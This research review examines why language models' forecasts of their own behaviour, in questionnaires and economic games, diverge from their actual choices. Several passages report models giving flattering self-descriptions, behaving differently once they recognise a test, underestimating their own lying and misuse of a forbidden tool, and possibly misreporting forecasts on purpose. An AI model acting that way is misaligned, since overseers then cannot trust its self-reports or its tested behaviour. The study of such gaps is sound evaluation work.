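Most of the evidence on flattering answers comes from questionnaires about traits, not from self-forecasts. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Display Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a personality questionnaire and varied the number of items they received at once. The more items a model received, the more its answers moved towards traits that people like. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to take an average person to about the 88th percentile,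 and Llama 3's moved by 0.98. According to Stanford HAI's *large language models just want to be liked*, models can identify a survey of psychological traits after a handful of questions.

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) found a similar shift in answers collected in April 2025 from GPT-4o, o1 and two smaller models. Each model played a random member of the public and saw the questionnaire items either one at a time or all together. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were healthier when the model saw all the items together. For example, GPT-4o mini's average depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27.

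O'Malley points out that a full questionnaire may change the answers for other reasons, such as by prompting a more clinical style. Another reason for doubt is that the healthier answers were also more realistic for a random member of the public. People in the general population score about 3 on that depression scale, and all 14 shifts brought the models closer to the published human averages.

A newer model also rates itself favorably. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 rated itself 4.27 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with human averages of 3.66 and 3.04. These ratings may be correct, since GPT-5 could well be more agreeable than most people.

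Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines how models' own values bias their answers. In a task about a donation bet, adding a sentence that described the prompt as a test of the model's behavior greatly reduced this bias.

Recognition therefore creates an idealizing bias only if it affects the forecast more than the choice. This is plausible because the question "What would you do?" is obviously about the model's behavior, while the task itself may look like ordinary work.

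### Text, training and the habit of agreeing

The models in Blandfort and Pawar's study made more flattering forecasts for themselves than for AI agents in general. A description of AI assistants as honest and helpful can't easily explain this difference, because it fits every assistant.

Training for approval is a more likely source of that difference. In *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, Salecha attributes the questionnaire results to this stage of training. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on eleven models, some base models and some trained to follow instructions. The models and about 500 people per survey answered questions about invented cases, such as how likely they would be to hire a certain applicant.

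This method varies several details at once in each case, which hides the purpose of the study. That reduces socially desirable answers from people, but it didn't do so with the models. People felt more distant from those from mostly Muslim countries, while some models rated Syrians as closer than Poles or Ukrainians. Socially desirable answers were especially common in the models trained to follow instructions. In tests that drew less attention to the groups, biases against marginalized people persisted.

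These are judgments of other people, not self-forecasts, but they suggest when training would cause an idealizing bias. If training improves a model's choices as much as its descriptions of them, its forecasts are accurate. The bias should appear when the moral issue is obvious in the question but not in the task. In a dictator game it is obvious in both, but it may not be obvious during a long office task in which a forbidden tool is the quickest solution.

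Contreras also suggests that training shapes how models describe themselves without making their behavior match. People's ratings of the models were most reliable for guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse), yet the models' self-ratings of guardedness correlated at −0.14 with people's ratings. Contreras hypothesizes that training treats caution as more of a virtue than brevity, so models describe themselves as careful however they behave. Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't fit this hypothesis, because it rated itself far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. But refusing too readily is also a fault, so a low self-rating may be the flattering answer.

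A habit of agreeing explains little of the bias. When Salecha and colleagues reversed the wording of all their items, the bias got smaller but didn't disappear. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found no general habit of agreeing in five models that answered questions about legal texts. In English, all five chose the second of two labels more often when the choice was reworded as a yes-or-no question, with "no" standing for that label. Four also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" meant agreement.

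If models also tend to answer "no" when forecasting their own choices, they will tend to give a flattering answer to "Would you lie?" and an unflattering one to "Would you share the money?" Asking for an amount avoids this problem. The models Blandfort and Pawar tested gave their forecasts as numbers out of 100, yet the forecasts were more flattering when the models were predicting their own behavior.

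### Misreporting on purpose

A model might also know what it would do but report something more flattering. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, showed that nine models can do this when told to. Each model played 50 invented people, with instructions either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. When the models rated statements one at a time, the instruction to impress made the scores significantly more flattering in all 45 combinations of model and trait. When they compared two statements that were about equally flattering, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.

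The models were following an instruction, so this isn't evidence that they deliberately flatter themselves when nobody asks them to. The paired format could help researchers find out whether they do. Researchers could ask a model whether it would be more likely to inflate a die roll or to keep money it had promised to return, instead of asking how often it would lie. If the two acts are about equally bad, neither answer makes the model look good.

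The models Blandfort and Pawar tested forecast their own lying better when they only had to compare two situations than when they had to give percentages. They may have deliberately misreported the percentages, or comparisons may just be easier. Changing the incentive would test for deliberate misreporting more directly. A model that misreports on purpose should give a more flattering forecast if told that the forecast will decide whether its developer releases it.

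### Allowing "it depends"

Some of the gap between the preferences models state and the choices they make comes from forcing them to answer. Mahajan and colleagues compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, when choosing between pairs of values in the abstract (stated preferences) and when choosing what to do in 3,000 dilemmas (revealed preferences). They varied whether a model could reply that it had no preference or that the answer depends. The study compared value rankings rather than forecasts of particular choices.

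| Stating preferences | Choosing in dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick one | Must pick one | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer neutrally | Must pick one | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer neutrally | May answer neutrally | Near zero or negative for many models |

When a model has to choose between two values it ranks about equally, its answer is mostly noise. Letting models answer neutrally when they state their values removes some of this noise, because the researchers ranked the values using only decisive answers. In the dilemmas, many models answered neutrally so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. The near-zero correlations therefore don't show that these models act against their values.

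The answer options also changed the apparent effect of capability. When models could state neutral preferences, the more capable of the 16 models with a published capability score matched their stated values better (a correlation of 0.58). When the models had to pick every time, the correlation was −0.20, indistinguishable from zero.

Studies could let models answer "it depends" when they forecast their choices, even though a model can't answer that way when it has to divide $10 in the game itself. This would separate firm forecasts from guesses, provided that studies report how often each model gives that answer, as they should with refusals.

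### From a principle to a case

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, measured how far models move when a general question becomes a concrete case. They wrote 23 general questions, each with ten paraphrases and several cases, and calculated

D = |P(principle in the cases) − P(principle in general)|

where each P is how often the model's answers follow a given principle. The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For fairness, the topic closest to the dictator game, it was 0.20 and 0.25. For reciprocity, which is closer to the trust game, it was 0.62 and 0.29.

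Some of this comes from the wording of the questions rather than inconsistency. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the cases, a self-driving car can avoid five pedestrians by hitting one person in half of them and two people in the other half. Suppose a model always accepts the general claim but swerves only when one person would die. It follows the principle in half of the cases, so D is 0.5, although the claim it accepted was only about sacrificing one person.

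In other pairs, the general question and the matching case measure different things. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, so the answer is a forecast about people. In the matching case, the model role-plays "Peter" and chooses between two women. D also has no sign, so it can't show whether models state nobler principles than they follow.

Even two self-reports can disagree when their formats differ. Contreras measured the same tendencies in 25 models with rating scales and with multiple-choice scenarios, and the models' rankings under the two methods were unrelated (average correlation −0.07). Andric also compared two formats, self-ratings of altruism and either-or choices, so some of the gap between them may come from the wording.

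### Repeating what was just said

Gu and colleagues recommend starting a new chat for every prompt, because a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers. This consistency can make its forecasts look misleadingly accurate. Suppose a model forecasts a gift of $5 or $3 at random, then gives the amount it forecast. The forecast is always right, but only because it determined the gift. If the model instead chooses the gift in a separate conversation, again picking $5 or $3 at random, the expected correlation between forecast and gift is zero and the average error is $1.

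Asking for the forecast and the choice in the same conversation can also hide an idealizing bias. If the model usually gives $3 but has just forecast $5, it may give $5 to match.

Kocielnik and colleagues found in June 2026 that models' stated intentions stopped predicting whether they gave in to someone else's opinion once the questionnaire and the behavioral test were in separate conversations, because the behavior changed. In Qwen 235B, the pattern of behavior across settings almost reversed (a correlation of −0.96). The settings that made the model give in most with the questionnaire in view made it give in least without it. The questionnaires asked models to evaluate a way of behaving, and the models tended to adopt it although nothing told them to.

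Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why self-reports and behavior might agree. Something stable in the model may produce both, or the self-report may still be in the prompt and influence the behavior. Agreement within one conversation could have either cause, so agreement across separate conversations is better evidence of something stable. In Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between self-reports and behavior rose from 0.38 to 0.66 when the conversations were separate.

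However, showing a model its earlier statement doesn't guarantee consistency. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into the prompt before the dilemmas, few models followed that ranking more closely, and the Claude models followed it less.

### Quick forecasts and reasoned choices

A forecast can also be wrong because the model reasons before the choice but not before the forecast. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. When the models had to answer immediately, they favored honesty about 80 percent of the time. They favored it more often when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally increased the difference.

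The models were recommending what someone else should do, so the study doesn't measure their own lying. But it shows how an error could arise without any bias. Suppose a model forecasts, without reasoning, that it will recommend honesty 80 percent of the time, but then reasons about each case and recommends honesty 90 percent of the time. Its forecast is 10 points less flattering than its actual recommendations.

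The arguments in the reasoning don't fully explain the change. Another model that read the reasoning with the decision removed identified 97 percent of the cases that ended in honest advice, but only 53 percent of those that ended in deceptive advice, which is about chance. Yuan and colleagues think deceptive answers are less stable, since rewording the dilemma or sampling a new answer also reversed them more often than honest ones.

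Some of that difference would arise by chance, because honest answers are more common. If every answer had an 80 percent chance of being honest, then on a second try 80 percent of the deceptive answers would become honest, while 20 percent of the honest ones would become deceptive. Researchers who select cases in which a model deceived, and then ask it to forecast those cases, could therefore find an idealizing bias where none exists.

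In economic games, reasoning makes models less generous. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) ran each game 100 times per model. In the dictator game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave away 41 percent on average without extended reasoning and 32 percent with it. In a public goods game, GPT-4o cooperated 96 percent of the time when it answered directly and 33 percent of the time after 15 steps of reasoning. If Claude, without reasoning, forecast that it would give 41 percent, the forecast would be 9 percentage points too high for the version that reasons. This would look like an idealizing bias, even though the forecast was correct for Claude without reasoning.

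*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) found that reasoning can also weaken the link between stated values and advice. Four models chose which of ten values their advice on a dilemma should encourage, then wrote the advice with or without four steps of reasoning. The researchers scored the match on a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers get about 0.30. Reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.453 to 0.415, with similar drops in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, but raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.477 to 0.498. The models reasoned only before giving advice, so some of the drop may come from comparing a quick statement with a reasoned answer. Using the same amount of reasoning for the forecast and the choice would remove this difference.

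### What remains when the wording matches

Even when Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test items, self-forecasts were 9 points more flattering than forecasts for AI agents in general. The two questions differed only in whom they asked about, so neither a habit of agreeing nor a general picture of AI assistants easily explains the gap. It could come from training that rewards admirable self-descriptions, from deliberate misreporting, or from models reacting more strongly to being tested when the question is about "you".

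How much of the gap between forecasts and conduct is due to wording depends on the behavior. Once models saw the full prompts, so that the wording matched, they no longer underestimated how much they would lie. They still underestimated how much they would misuse a forbidden tool, although they saw only the beginning of each task. About 10 of the remaining 29 points of error came from asking models about themselves.

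No one knows how much of that remainder is sincere. Asking base models and their trained versions the same forecasting questions would help show what training contributes, and varying what a model can gain from its forecast would test for deliberate misreporting. For dictator games, we don't even know whether there is a gap between forecasts and choices when the wording and the amount of reasoning match.
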